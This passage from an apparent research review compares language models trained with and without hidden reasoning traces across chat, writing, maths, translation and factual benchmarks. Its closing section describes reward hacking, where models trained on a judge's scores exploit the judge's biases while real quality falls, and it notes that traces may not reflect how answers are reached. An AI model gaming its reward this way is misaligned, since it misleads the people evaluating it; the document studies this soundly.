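A fair test of traces compares each model with its matched direct-response baseline rather than with the model before training. TPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's AlpacaEval win rate from 24.9% to 52.5%, but the direct-response baseline reached 48.4%. About 85% of the improvement therefore came without traces, and traces can account for only the remaining 4.1 points.

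The same caution applies to comparisons with larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues report that their best model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged 54.1 across the three chat benchmarks and Creative Writing v3, ahead of GPT-4o at 53.2 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 32.1. The direct-response baseline, trained without traces, averaged 47.8 on the same four tests. It also beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but not GPT-4o.

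### TPO and its baselines

TPO's best score on Arena-Hard was 37.3%, against 33.0% for the baseline. Both main results come from the default setup, and *Thinking LLMs* also reports results for three other setups. The table gives each model's score from its best round.

| Judge | Training prompts | Thought prompt | AlpacaEval, direct | AlpacaEval, TPO | Arena-Hard, direct | Arena-Hard, TPO |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
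| Self-Taught Evaluator | Synthetic | Generic | 43.6 | 47.6 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| ArmoRM | Synthetic | Generic | 48.1 | 51.1 | 31.4 | 32.8 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | Generic | 48.4 | 50.2 | 33.0 | 31.8 |
| ArmoRM | UltraFeedback | Specific | 48.4 | 52.5 | 33.0 | 37.3 |

TPO led on AlpacaEval in all four setups, by 1.8 to 4.1 points. On Arena-Hard it led in two and trailed in two, with an average lead of about half a point. The headline setup has the largest lead on both benchmarks, so repeating the method with another judge or prompt would probably give a smaller gain, and perhaps none on Arena-Hard.

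### Which kinds of request gained

The TPO paper examines where thinking helps, using unused UltraFeedback prompts sorted into 20 categories of 200 each. GPT-4 Turbo compared TPO's response to each prompt with the baseline's. A clear win counted as 1, a narrow win as 0.75 and a tie as 0.5.

In the default setup, win rates ranged from roughly 50% to the mid-50s. Research and analysis had the highest, followed by language and translation, marketing and sales, mathematics, personal development, and health. Content writing, business and finance, game development, and creative writing came last, with little or no gain. Marketing's high rank is surprising. So is creative writing's place at the bottom, since a poem is one of the paper's main examples of a task that benefits from planning.

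Neither result is reliable, because the order of the categories changed with the thought prompt. With the generic prompt, mathematics and programming came first, and marketing and sales fell from third place to last. TPO's win rate against its baseline also fell below 50% in some categories. The order changed again when the Self-Taught Evaluator judged 500 prompts per category. *Thinking LLMs* warns that it is hard to say which category benefits most, and names only mathematics, language and translation, and reasoning as benefiting consistently.

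The 7-point margin of error for each category is about as large as the whole spread between categories. Pooling all 4,000 prompts would reduce the margin to about 1.5 points, so the test is much better suited to detecting a small overall advantage than to ranking categories.

The choice of evaluation judge also mattered. TPO did better in the category test when the Self-Taught Evaluator was both the training judge and the evaluation judge. That result came from the round 3 model, which trailed its baseline on Arena-Hard by almost six points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. The two tests use different prompts, but part of the apparent gain may be closer agreement with the training judge's preferences.

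### The matched pairs in the RLMT study

The table shows the matched pairs that Bhaskar and colleagues trained with GRPO. "Overall" is the average score on seven benchmarks covering chat, creative writing, factual recall, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Starting model | Chat, direct | Chat, traces | Creative Writing v3, direct | Creative Writing v3, traces | Overall, direct | Overall, traces |
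|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm start | 32.1 | 35.4 | 84.2 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, warm start | 31.0 | 34.7 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 38.7 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, warm start | 35.8 | 44.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 45.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, warm start | 31.8 | 39.2 | 72.6 | 75.6 | 40.0 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | 9.8 | 15.6 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 25.4 | 28.7 |
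| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | 23.5 | 29.0 | 50.7 | 54.0 | 33.5 | 36.4 |

Training with traces raised the chat average in all six pairs, by 3.3 to 8.2 points. It also raised the average in all six DPO pairs and in five of the six PPO pairs, and the remaining PPO pair tied. The 18 pairs aren't independent experiments because they share judges, prompts and benchmarks, but chance alone would rarely produce such a consistent result.

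The warm-started Llama base model is the main exception. It scored lower with traces than without them on creative writing (80.9 against 84.2), Arena-Hard (15.9 against 16.3) and IFBench, a test of following precise instructions (15.6 against 17.7). Traces also lowered the MMLU-Redux scores of the other three warm-started models. Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop, from 72.8 without traces to 67.3 with them.

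Training with traces kept its advantage when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced WildBench's usual opponents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored −15.8 after training with traces and −27.5 after training without them. Both versions lost to Gemini on average, but the gap between them was 11.7 points, compared with 8.4 on the standard benchmark.

On IFEval, an easier test with instructions such as avoiding commas, preference training lowered scores with or without traces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 75.6 originally, 61.2 after training without traces and 57.1 after training with them. Bhaskar and colleagues blame the reward model, which they think is poor at detecting whether a response obeys such rules. A plan can list every constraint, but training does little to reinforce following them if the judge doesn't detect violations.

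### Where the advantage arises

The model with traces may already be ahead before preference training, because the warm start trained it on traces from Gemini. A lead at the end of training therefore doesn't show that preference training taught the model to use its traces. The next table gives the difference in chat average between models with and without traces at each stage.

| Starting model | Before preference training | After DPO | After GRPO |
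|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm start | 4.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, warm start | 6.8 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, warm start | 0.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, warm start | 4.0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | −0.3 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | −1.0 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

For the warm-started base models, the whole lead of the models with traces comes from imitating Gemini. Preference training then improved the direct-response models slightly more than the models with traces, so the gap shrank. These runs alone would suggest that copying good plans helps and that optimising them adds nothing.

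The instruction-tuned models showed the opposite pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained almost nothing from traces after the warm start, and nearly all of its 8.2-point lead appeared during GRPO. The runs without a warm start are stronger evidence that preference training can teach a model to use traces, because those models had no examples to copy and started slightly behind. TPO's model also started behind and then moved ahead. The DPO gaps without a warm start are weaker evidence, since those models still performed very poorly. The Llama base model's overall average was lower with traces than without, because its MMLU-Redux score fell to 14.5.

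If a point means something different at high scores than at low ones, that could explain a gap that narrows slightly, but not one that grows from 0.9 to 8.2.

### What people preferred

All the results so far depend on judge models. As a check, Bhaskar and colleagues had people rank three models' responses to each of 50 random WildBench prompts, without knowing which model had written each one. The models were the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B trained with traces, its direct-response counterpart, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

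The model with traces beat the model without them on 62% of prompts, or 31 out of 50. The 95% interval runs from about 49% to 75%, so it includes the 50% expected if the two models were equally good. If people really prefer the model with traces 62% of the time, a study would need about 135 prompts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The researchers noticed no significant difference in length between the two models' responses, so length is unlikely to explain the preference.

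The same rankings also raise a doubt about the judges. People preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the small direct-response model on 60% of prompts, but WildBench's judge gave the small model 33.2 and Llama 16.3. With 50 prompts, this could be chance as well. If a larger study confirmed it, though, much of the benchmark gain from preference training would not be noticeable to readers, and a gap of a few points between two trained models would be even harder to interpret.

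### Mathematics

GSM8K has known answers, so it can test TPO without a judge. The researchers asked the questions both as written and with an added instruction to output only the number. The instruction was meant to stop the model from showing its working in the response, so that only a trace could contain it.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Answer only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained, direct response | 79.2 | 69.7 |
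| Untrained, thought prompt | 77.1 | 57.2 |
| Direct-response baseline, synthetic prompts | 77.6 | 51.3 |
| TPO, generic prompt, synthetic prompts | 78.2 | 21.4 |
| TPO, generic prompt, UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 10.2 |
| TPO, specific prompt, UltraFeedback | 70.6 | 43.4 |

The trained models' figures are from round 4. In the answer-only test, training reduced the direct model's accuracy from 69.7% to 51.3%, and every TPO model scored lower still. On ordinary questions, shown in the first column, both TPO models with the generic prompt scored about as well as the untrained model, so they could still solve the problems when they were free to show their working in the response. Their answer-only scores were probably low because they had stopped doing calculations in their traces, perhaps by applying the answer-only instruction to the trace as well.

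The model with the specific prompt lost accuracy on ordinary questions, falling to 70.6%. The same setup had the best chat scores, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred its mathematics responses to the baseline's in the category test. The questions were different, but the contrast suggests that a judge can prefer a model's responses even when they aren't correct more often. *Thinking LLMs* attributes the losses to its training setup, in which only 2.2% of prompts were mathematical and the judge couldn't reliably check the answers.

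RLMT gave no clear advantage on mathematics either. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.2% after GRPO with traces and 50.6% without them, and both Qwen models also did slightly better without traces. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained the Llama base model on equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts. It scored 24.0% on MATH-500 with traces and 21.4% without, so the mixture may restore some of the benefit of traces, though a difference this small on 500 problems could be noise. The mixture also lowered the AlpacaEval score of the model with traces from 52.3 to 39.0.

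### Translation

Translation is a useful intermediate case because it has many acceptable answers, but each can be compared with a human reference. *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation* (Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) tested six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on translation from English into ten languages, running each model with its thinking mode on and off.

Thinking made almost no difference to translation quality. On MetricX, an automatic estimate of translation errors, scores with and without thinking usually differed by less than half a point, and Qwen3-32B made fewer errors without thinking in eight of the ten languages. The results were the same on two other benchmarks and at several sampling temperatures.

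They also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to translate from English into Xhosa. A teacher model wrote explanations of how to reach each translation, in six styles, but none beat training on the translations alone. Traces that contained attempts at the translation raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference translation, by up to 3.5 points. Using the teacher to improve the reference translations or write new ones helped more, and didn't require the fine-tuned model to generate extra text.

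This seems to conflict with TPO's consistent gains on language and translation, but that category covers more than translation, and a judge model scored it without reference translations. TPO's specific prompt also requires a draft, which is what helped in the Xhosa experiment. Qwen3's developers hadn't trained its traces specifically for translation, so the test of existing models can't rule out a gain from such training. However, Zebaze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zheng et al. in which thinking didn't help even after GRPO that rewarded only the final translation, a setup very close to RLMT's.

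### Factual questions

Reasoning can also make a model worse at recalling facts. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the thinking and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the thinking version answered 18.9% correctly and the instruction-tuned version 22.1%. The researchers think that long traces introduce irrelevant associations and unverified claims, which lead to wrong answers.

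Starting the thinking model's trace with the first few tokens of a direct answer raised accuracy to 20.7% and cut the average output from 1,255 tokens to 891. Reinforcement learning built on the same technique raised accuracy to 28.3%. The resulting model still reasons, but it proposes an answer first and then reconsiders it. The original loss of accuracy therefore seems to come from the kind of trace rather than from having one.

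The loss doesn't appear on every factual test. On AA-Omniscience, the thinking version scored 16.1% and the instruction-tuned version 10.5%, though the two were trained differently and so aren't a matched pair. The RLMT pairs are better matched, and traces raised PopQA scores in four of the six GRPO pairs. The warm-started Llama base model gained the most, rising from 24.5% to 30.3%. Training on chat preferences therefore doesn't have to produce traces that interfere with recall.

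### Reasoning learned from mathematics

Thinking may not be a general skill that a model can learn on mathematics and then use to write better essays. Bhaskar and colleagues used the three chat benchmarks and Creative Writing v3 to test four open models trained on mathematical reasoning. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces and averaged 19.9. The team's own model, trained from a Llama base model of the same size, averaged 46.8.

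Most of that 27-point gap comes from the warm start and preference training on chat rather than from traces. The direct-response counterpart of the RLMT model also had both, and it averages 45.1 on the same tests. The comparison does show that learning to reason about mathematics is no substitute for training on open-ended requests, although one of the mathematics models, OpenThinker2-7B, did fairly well. It averaged 37.4, close to the 38.5 of the direct-response model trained from Qwen2.5-7B, and RLMT raised it to 40.5.

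*R2-Write* (2026) found that existing reasoning models mostly plan when they write and rarely check their work or backtrack, which are the habits that help them most in mathematics. This may explain the poor transfer. Training models to reflect on and revise their drafts improved results on several writing benchmarks.

### Larger models

Neither main study trains a model with more than 8 billion parameters. *Thinking LLMs* leaves larger models to future work, and Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that training a model of 12 billion parameters or more would need at least 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Larger models might write better plans, or they might need written plans less because they can do more in a single pass.

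The best evidence at a larger scale comes from *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), in which Wu, Bai and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter base version of Qwen2.5 to write very long texts. They ran GRPO twice, once with a prompt asking for extensive planning and once with a prompt asking for the text directly. The reward combined a writing score from a model trained on human preferences, a length score for staying near a suitable word count, and a format score that also penalised repetition.

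As with TPO, the model with traces started behind the direct-response model and later overtook it. Its final rating on Arena-Write, a set of 100 writing requests, was about 1,200, compared with about 700 for the other model. On the usual Elo scale, a 500-point gap means the stronger side wins about 95% of the time, which is a far larger advantage than any in the two main studies.

The kind of task probably explains part of the result. Two-fifths of the Arena-Write requests ask for more than 2,000 words, and a plan can help a model divide up a long text and end it at the right length. The model trained with traces also earned higher length scores. The researchers built their writing reward from Qwen2.5-72B and used the same model as the evaluation judge, so the test may favour whatever the training rewarded. The comparison used one run with traces and one without, and the result may not carry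 over to short emails or advice.

Thinking showed no clear benefit, however, in a study of scientific research plans. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained the instruction-tuned and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B with the same reward model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated their plans about equally, although the thinking version took more than twice the computation for the same number of steps. The researchers suspect that the thinking version gained less because its earlier training focused on mathematics and code. They therefore trained only instruction-tuned models in their main experiments, including one with 30 billion parameters, and left open whether thinking would help at that size.

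For very short texts, the option to skip the trace may matter more than the size of the model. *UniCreative* (2026) found that requiring Qwen3 models to plan hurt their results on Blessing, a test of short-form writing. The 1.7-billion-parameter thinking model scored 64.2%, and reached 90.0% after reinforcement learning that let it skip planning. The experiment changed both the training and the option to skip, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. On instructions with strict constraints, *When Thinking Fails* recovered much of the accuracy lost to reasoning by using a classifier to decide when a model should reason. TPO and RLMT require a trace for every request, and their average results may hide some requests that would have gone better without one.

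### Extra tokens as a rival explanation

A matched baseline without traces doesn't control for the extra computation that a trace provides before the visible response begins. The advantage of training with traces could come from that computation, regardless of what the traces contain.

The total amount of text is unlikely to explain TPO's results. After one round of training, TPO with the generic prompt averaged 606 characters of thought and 1,638 of response, a total of 2,244, compared with 2,787 for the direct-response baseline. With the specific prompt, the total was 3,044, or 9% more than the baseline. TPO's models mostly moved text from the response to the trace. This still gave them more computation before the response began, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from placing tokens there.

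RLMT's traces averaged about 260 tokens. When Bhaskar and colleagues cut them off before 128 tokens, the Llama base model's chat average fell from 35.4 to 27.2, below the 32.1 of its direct-response counterpart. This is consistent with traces helping by adding computation, but cutting a plan short also removes content and puts the model in a situation that didn't occur in training.

Two further controls would help. One would train the model with meaningless filler of the same length in place of the trace, since the earlier experiment with dots covered only prompted models and problems with exact answers. The other would let the direct-response model use the same number of tokens in another way, such as revising its response or writing several and keeping the one the judge prefers. Neither main study includes these controls, so the results are evidence that traces beat a single direct response,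 but not that they beat every other use of the same computation.

The direct-response baseline may also learn to reason in its visible responses. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) trained three models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with their thinking mode switched off. Their responses still became longer and more reflective. In the largest model, the internal activations shifted towards thinking mode by 56% of the original difference between the two modes. These tasks had answers that could be marked right or wrong, and the effect may be weaker for essays. But if a baseline learns to plan in its visible response, the comparison will measure only the benefit of planning in a separate, hidden trace, and will underestimate the value of planning itself.

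## What the trained traces contain and what they contribute

The judge never reads the reasoning traces, but preference training changes them as well as the responses. The traces became shorter over four rounds of TPO, and longer in an RLMT run that started from a base model.

### Trace length

The table gives the average length of TPO's traces in characters. The model trained on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM as the judge.

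| Round | Generic thought prompt | Specific thought prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 815 | 2,125 |
| 1 | 605 | 1,560 |
| 2 | 467 | 1,430 |
| 3 | 346 | 1,320 |
| 4 | 314 | 1,494 |

Traces shrank by 61% with the generic prompt and 30% with the specific one, although traces with the specific prompt grew by 13% in the last round.

*Thinking LLMs* describes the model as learning to condense its thoughts without direct supervision. One possible reason is that much of the early text did not help the response. The model may also have learned to stop sooner because format failures, some of which had kept redrafting, served as rejected examples. The length penalty on responses could also have shortened the traces if outputs with short responses tended to have short traces. The paper tests none of these explanations. Comparing the trace lengths of chosen and rejected outputs would be an easy first check.

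In the RLMT run, Bhaskar and colleagues trained the Llama base model with GRPO and no warm start, and its traces and responses both grew longer. The model had little ability to plan a response at the start, so its traces may have grown because it learned to plan. RLMT's objective also has no length penalty, and a longer response gives the model more to plan. These explanations are untested too. The two studies differ in starting model, judge, algorithm and length control, and any of these differences could explain the opposite trends.

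The categories with longer traces aren't necessarily the ones that benefit more. TPO's models wrote longer traces for research, art and writing, and shorter ones for conversation, language, mathematics and general knowledge. Yet mathematics and language were among the few categories in which TPO consistently beat its baseline.

### Planning habits

Many of TPO's traces are short lists of things to cover. For example, before answering a question about soil for cacti, the model writes that cacti come from dry regions and that it should consider the soil's acidity. It then expands these notes into sections on drainage, acidity and other properties in the response.

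In one example with the specific prompt, the user asks for a program to calculate Elo ratings for a chess tournament. The model outlines the steps, criticises the outline for lacking detail and then writes the program. *Thinking LLMs* counts this as a success and contrasts it with the direct-response baseline, whose program contains a mistake. However, the rating formula in the outline is wrong. The model says its final program uses the standard formula, so it seems to have recovered from the error, although its evaluation didn't mention it.

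The repeated drafting that caused some format failures was also a learned habit, since the prompt didn't ask for it. It could help, but it sometimes led to a wrong answer.

Bhaskar and colleagues looked for such habits more systematically. They compared the traces that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote for WildBench's 1,024 requests after the warm start and after GRPO. GPT-4.1-mini listed the characteristics of each trace, looked for consistent differences in batches of 20 requests, and summarised the differences from ten batches. For each of the 1,024 requests, it then decided which of the two traces showed each characteristic more strongly.

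After the warm start, the model typically divided its response into sections and subsections, then used a checklist to guide the plan. After GRPO, it more often began by listing the user's constraints and the relevant subtopics, then grouped related ideas into themes before planning the details. It also returned to earlier parts of the plan to revise them or add cross-references, whereas plans from the warm-started model usually ran straight from start to finish. In a plan for a series of tweets, for example, the model lists the requirements, arranges the tweets, checks them against the list and notes what to change.

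Bhaskar and colleagues believe that good writers often work this way. That is plausible, but the labels come from a single language model, which proposed the characteristics and counted them. The analysis also doesn't connect the habits to better responses. The trained model learned to list constraints more often, but its score on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, fell from 72.3 after the warm start to 57.1 after GRPO.

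### Changing the trace of a trained model

A model trained with traces could beat its direct-response baseline because writing a trace improves the response that follows, or because training with traces changed the weights in ways that improve responses even without a trace. The matched win rates combine both effects. To separate them, researchers have to keep the trained model fixed and change what it writes before responding.

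Bhaskar and colleagues did this with the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B after GRPO. They cut its traces short, as described earlier, and also lengthened them by adding a one-sentence instruction to re-analyse the plan whenever the model was about to stop before 513 tokens. The column for about 260 tokens shows the model with its traces unaltered, and the first column of scores is for the separate model trained without traces.

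| Benchmark | No trace | Under 128 tokens | About 260 tokens | Over 512 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildBench | 33.2 | 23.5 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| AlpacaEval | 46.7 | 44.9 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 16.3 | 13.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 |
| Chat average | 32.1 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 84.2 | 73.3 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| PopQA | 24.5 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 30.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 61.2 | 56.3 | 61.7 | 60.5 |

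Cutting the traces short lowered the chat average by 8.2 points, and extending them raised it by 2.1, which is good evidence that the model uses its traces on chat. The extension helped most on WildBench, which checks responses against specific requirements, and made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. It may have helped because the added sentence prompted the model to review its plan, not because of the extra tokens.

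The drop in the short setting probably overstates the value of a complete trace, because in training the model never had to stop partway through a plan.

On PopQA, by contrast, the model trained with traces beat the one trained without them by almost six points at every budget, so its advantage on factual recall doesn't depend on long traces. The advantage may come from the weights, or from a few words of reasoning that fit within even the smallest budget.

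A more complete intervention is to remove the trace. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) did this by putting an empty pair of thinking tags before the response, which made the model answer immediately. They used the 7-billion-parameter size of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage: supervised training on 2.3 million reasoning examples, DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

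GPT-4.1-mini judged the results. The first three rows of the table give win rates against the original base model on general instructions (Alpaca), conversations about contested values (PRISM) and stories (WritingPrompts). The fourth gives win rates against reference summaries of news articles. The WildBench row uses a version of the benchmark that scores each response individually, from −8 to 10.

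| Test | Supervised, trace | Supervised, no trace | DPO, trace | DPO, no trace | Final, trace | Final, no trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpaca | 84.3 | 83.4 | 95.2 | 88.0 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| PRISM | 92.5 | 88.6 | 95.7 | 92.0 | 93.7 | 88.6 |
| WritingPrompts | 96.8 | 92.5 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 93.3 |
| News summaries | 97.2 | 55.6 | 91.6 | 44.7 | 97.8 | 49.6 |
| WildBench | 4.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

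After DPO, removing the trace lowered the Alpaca win rate from 95.2% to 88.0%, which means the model lost to the base model two and a half times as often. But on the same prompts, the trace made no clear difference after supervised training or in the final model. The value of a trace can evidently change between training stages.

The table also provides evidence for the second effect, an improvement in the weights. DPO raised the Alpaca win rate by 10.9 points with the trace and 4.6 points without it. On PRISM and WritingPrompts, the no-trace scores improved by at least as much as the scores with traces. Training on outputs that contain traces can therefore improve direct responses too. But in the BVPO experiments described earlier, ordinary DPO on traces lowered one model's Arena-Hard score with the trace turned off.

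The large drops are harder to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues call the empty trace an out-of-distribution test because it differs from the models' training conditions. Summarising a news article needs little planning, yet the final model's win rate on that task fell from 97.8% to 49.6%. Its summaries of the same article also became much more varied, which suggests that the model was behaving erratically as well as missing a plan. Such a malfunction is less likely to explain the Alpaca and story results, because the models still won most of those comparisons. Another difference from TPO is that Olmo 3 had learned from millions of traces before its DPO stage, whereas TPO started with an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

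### Causal importance on tasks with definite outcomes

Tasks with short answers allow more precise tests. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure how much a model's answer depends on its trace by stopping the trace at every token. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after the whole trace. The causal importance of the reasoning is

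$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k, p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with these probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases.

Suppose a trace has 100 tokens, and the probability of the final answer is 10% for the first 50 and 90% after that. The divergence between 10% and 90% is 0.37 with natural logarithms, so the CIR is about 0.18. If the probability is 90% from the first token, the CIR is zero and the rest of the trace has no effect on the answer. The CIR can also be low because the decisive step came early. If the probability rose after five tokens, the CIR would be about 0.02, although the answer would depend on the trace just as much.

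Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation, rewarding only correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Gains in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in CIR. Sufficiency of reasoning, a second measure, fell on 17 tasks. This measure is whether another model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. Some traces had become vague plans that restated the problem without working through it.

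To test whether these traces helped in training, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models with traces were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those without. On tasks where at least one measure was high, they were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is stronger evidence than the CIR scores alone because it doesn't depend on where in the trace the decisive step occurs.

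Two changes made the traces matter more. The first was supervised training on traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, 64 examples per run raised the final CIR from about 0.05 to 0.4 and also improved accuracy. The second was adding CIR or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding one usually improved the other, with little effect on accuracy.

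The first remedy resembles RLMT's warm start, which may be one reason RLMT's chat scores depend so clearly on the trace. TPO had no such stage. But Yu and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers, and CIR would need changes before it could measure a trace's effect on an essay. Any particular 500-word response has a probability close to zero with or without a trace, so CIR would always be near zero. Measuring how much each part of the trace lowers the response's perplexity would be more promising.

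Judging responses alone does not guarantee that traces remain an accurate record of how a model reached its response.

Traces also seem to have little influence on whether a model complies with a request or refuses it. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied this decision in four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using about 2,500 harmful prompts and a larger set of harmless ones. A simple classifier predicted the final decision from the model's internal activations at the first token of the trace, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. Predictions from the word the model wrote at that point were much less accurate.

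The researchers then cut traces off at different points and sampled eight responses from each. If q is the share of responses that refuse, 4q(1 − q) measures how unsettled the outcome still is. It is 0 when all or none of the responses refuse and 1 when half do. The average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace. A split of 95% to 5% gives 0.19.

Switching thinking on or off left the majority decision to comply or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the decision changed, each model either complied more often with both harmful and harmless prompts or refused both more often, so none improved on both types. In many traces the model appeared to weigh the decision, with sentences leaning first one way and then the other, but about 74% of these shifts came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

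Compliance is a choice between two outcomes, and for many prompts the right one may have been obvious from the start. This result doesn't conflict with the token-budget experiment, because a plan can improve an essay's structure and detail without changing its main idea. The result is more relevant to advice, where a model could settle on a recommendation before it starts the trace, then use the trace to organise reasons for it. The response might win more comparisons without the recommendation being any better.

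### Rewarding useful steps in the trace

Another way to make traces matter is to train particular kinds of thinking into them. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first measured how much existing reasoning models gain from thinking, using three pairs of models or settings, each with and without thinking. Thinking added 0.2 to 0.9 points out of 100 on WritingBench, a test of varied writing tasks, and 44 to 49 points on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Lack of room to improve doesn't explain the small gain on WritingBench, because MATH-500 scores started higher and still rose by 6.6 to 9.6 points. Only one of the three comparisons used the same weights in both modes, but all three showed the same pattern.

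Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of checking and backtracking noted earlier. Although nobody can verify that a story is beautiful, a judge model can often spot repetition, a faulty citation or a missed instruction. Their method aims to teach models to find and fix such problems in the trace.

Two models produced the training examples. The first wrote a response, and the second scored it against criteria for that request and gave feedback. The first model then rewrote the feedback as its own thought, identifying the problem and proposing a solution, and revised the response. The researchers kept only revisions that raised the score, which gave them 3,000 examples for supervised training. They selected another 5,000 requests for reinforcement learning with PPO.

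During reinforcement learning, a judge compares the response with a good reference response. The answer reward $R_a$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge also picks out each passage in the trace where the model identifies a problem and proposes a change. A passage scores +1 if the problem is real, the proposed change fits the criteria and the final response carries it out. Otherwise it scores −1. The process reward $R_p$ is the average over these passages, and the total is

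$$R = \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p \quad \text{if } R_a > 0, \qquad R = 0 \quad \text{if } R_a = 0$$

where α lies between 0 and 1. If three of four passages pass, $R_p$ is 0.5, and with α = 0.5 a winning response earns 0.75. The condition that $R_a$ be positive prevents the model from earning a reward for careful-looking revisions that end in a losing response. It also has an odd side effect. With α = 0.5, a response that ties with the reference after entirely useless reflections earns −0.25, which is less than a losing response earns.

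The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. DeepResearchGym tests research reports, and DiscoX tests translation.

| Training | WritingBench | DeepResearchGym quality | DiscoX accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71.8 | 5.98 | 18.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 78.4 | 6.86 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary distilled examples, then reinforcement learning | 80.2 | 7.25 | 20.4 |
| Examples with reflection and revision | 80.7 | 7.19 | 22.7 |
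| The same, then reinforcement learning with the answer reward | 82.2 | 7.46 | 23.2 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with both rewards | 83.8 | 7.80 | 23.5 |

The process reward added 1.6 of the 12 points gained on WritingBench. The examples contributed more, but their final responses had also gone through several rounds of feedback, so the model may have learned from better responses as well as better traces. On DiscoX, the process reward slightly lowered the scores for fluency and appropriateness.

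The process reward is still the cleaner test, because both runs began with the same supervised training. Like the checklist bonus described earlier, it suggests that judging a trace can help if the judge has specific things to check. This judge also checks whether the response acts on each criticism, so its reward links the trace to the response, which a reward for good-looking reasoning wouldn't do.

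Think-with-Rubrics has the trace first state the criteria that a good response should meet. RLMT's model moved towards a similar habit without being told to. The model's IFEval score fell, which is a reason to check the response against the stated criteria.

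## How trained models exploit the judge

Training on a judge's scores reinforces whatever the judge rates highly, including its mistakes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

$$J(x, y) = q(x, y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here q is the real quality of the response, B is the effect of the judge's biases and ε is random error. Raising B increases the model's reward as much as raising q by the same amount. Reward hacking occurs when training raises B while q stays the same or falls.

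Nobody can observe q directly, so researchers compare the training judge with a better one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to answer medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check each response against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model on a separate benchmark. The two scores rose together until about step 240, when Sonnet's peaked at 31.2%. Sonnet's score then declined while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Sonnet's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. A difference in strictness can't explain this, because it would shift one curve up or down without making it fall as the other rises.

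Gao and colleagues found a formula for this rise and fall in 2023. As Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) summarise it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the real gain depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy:

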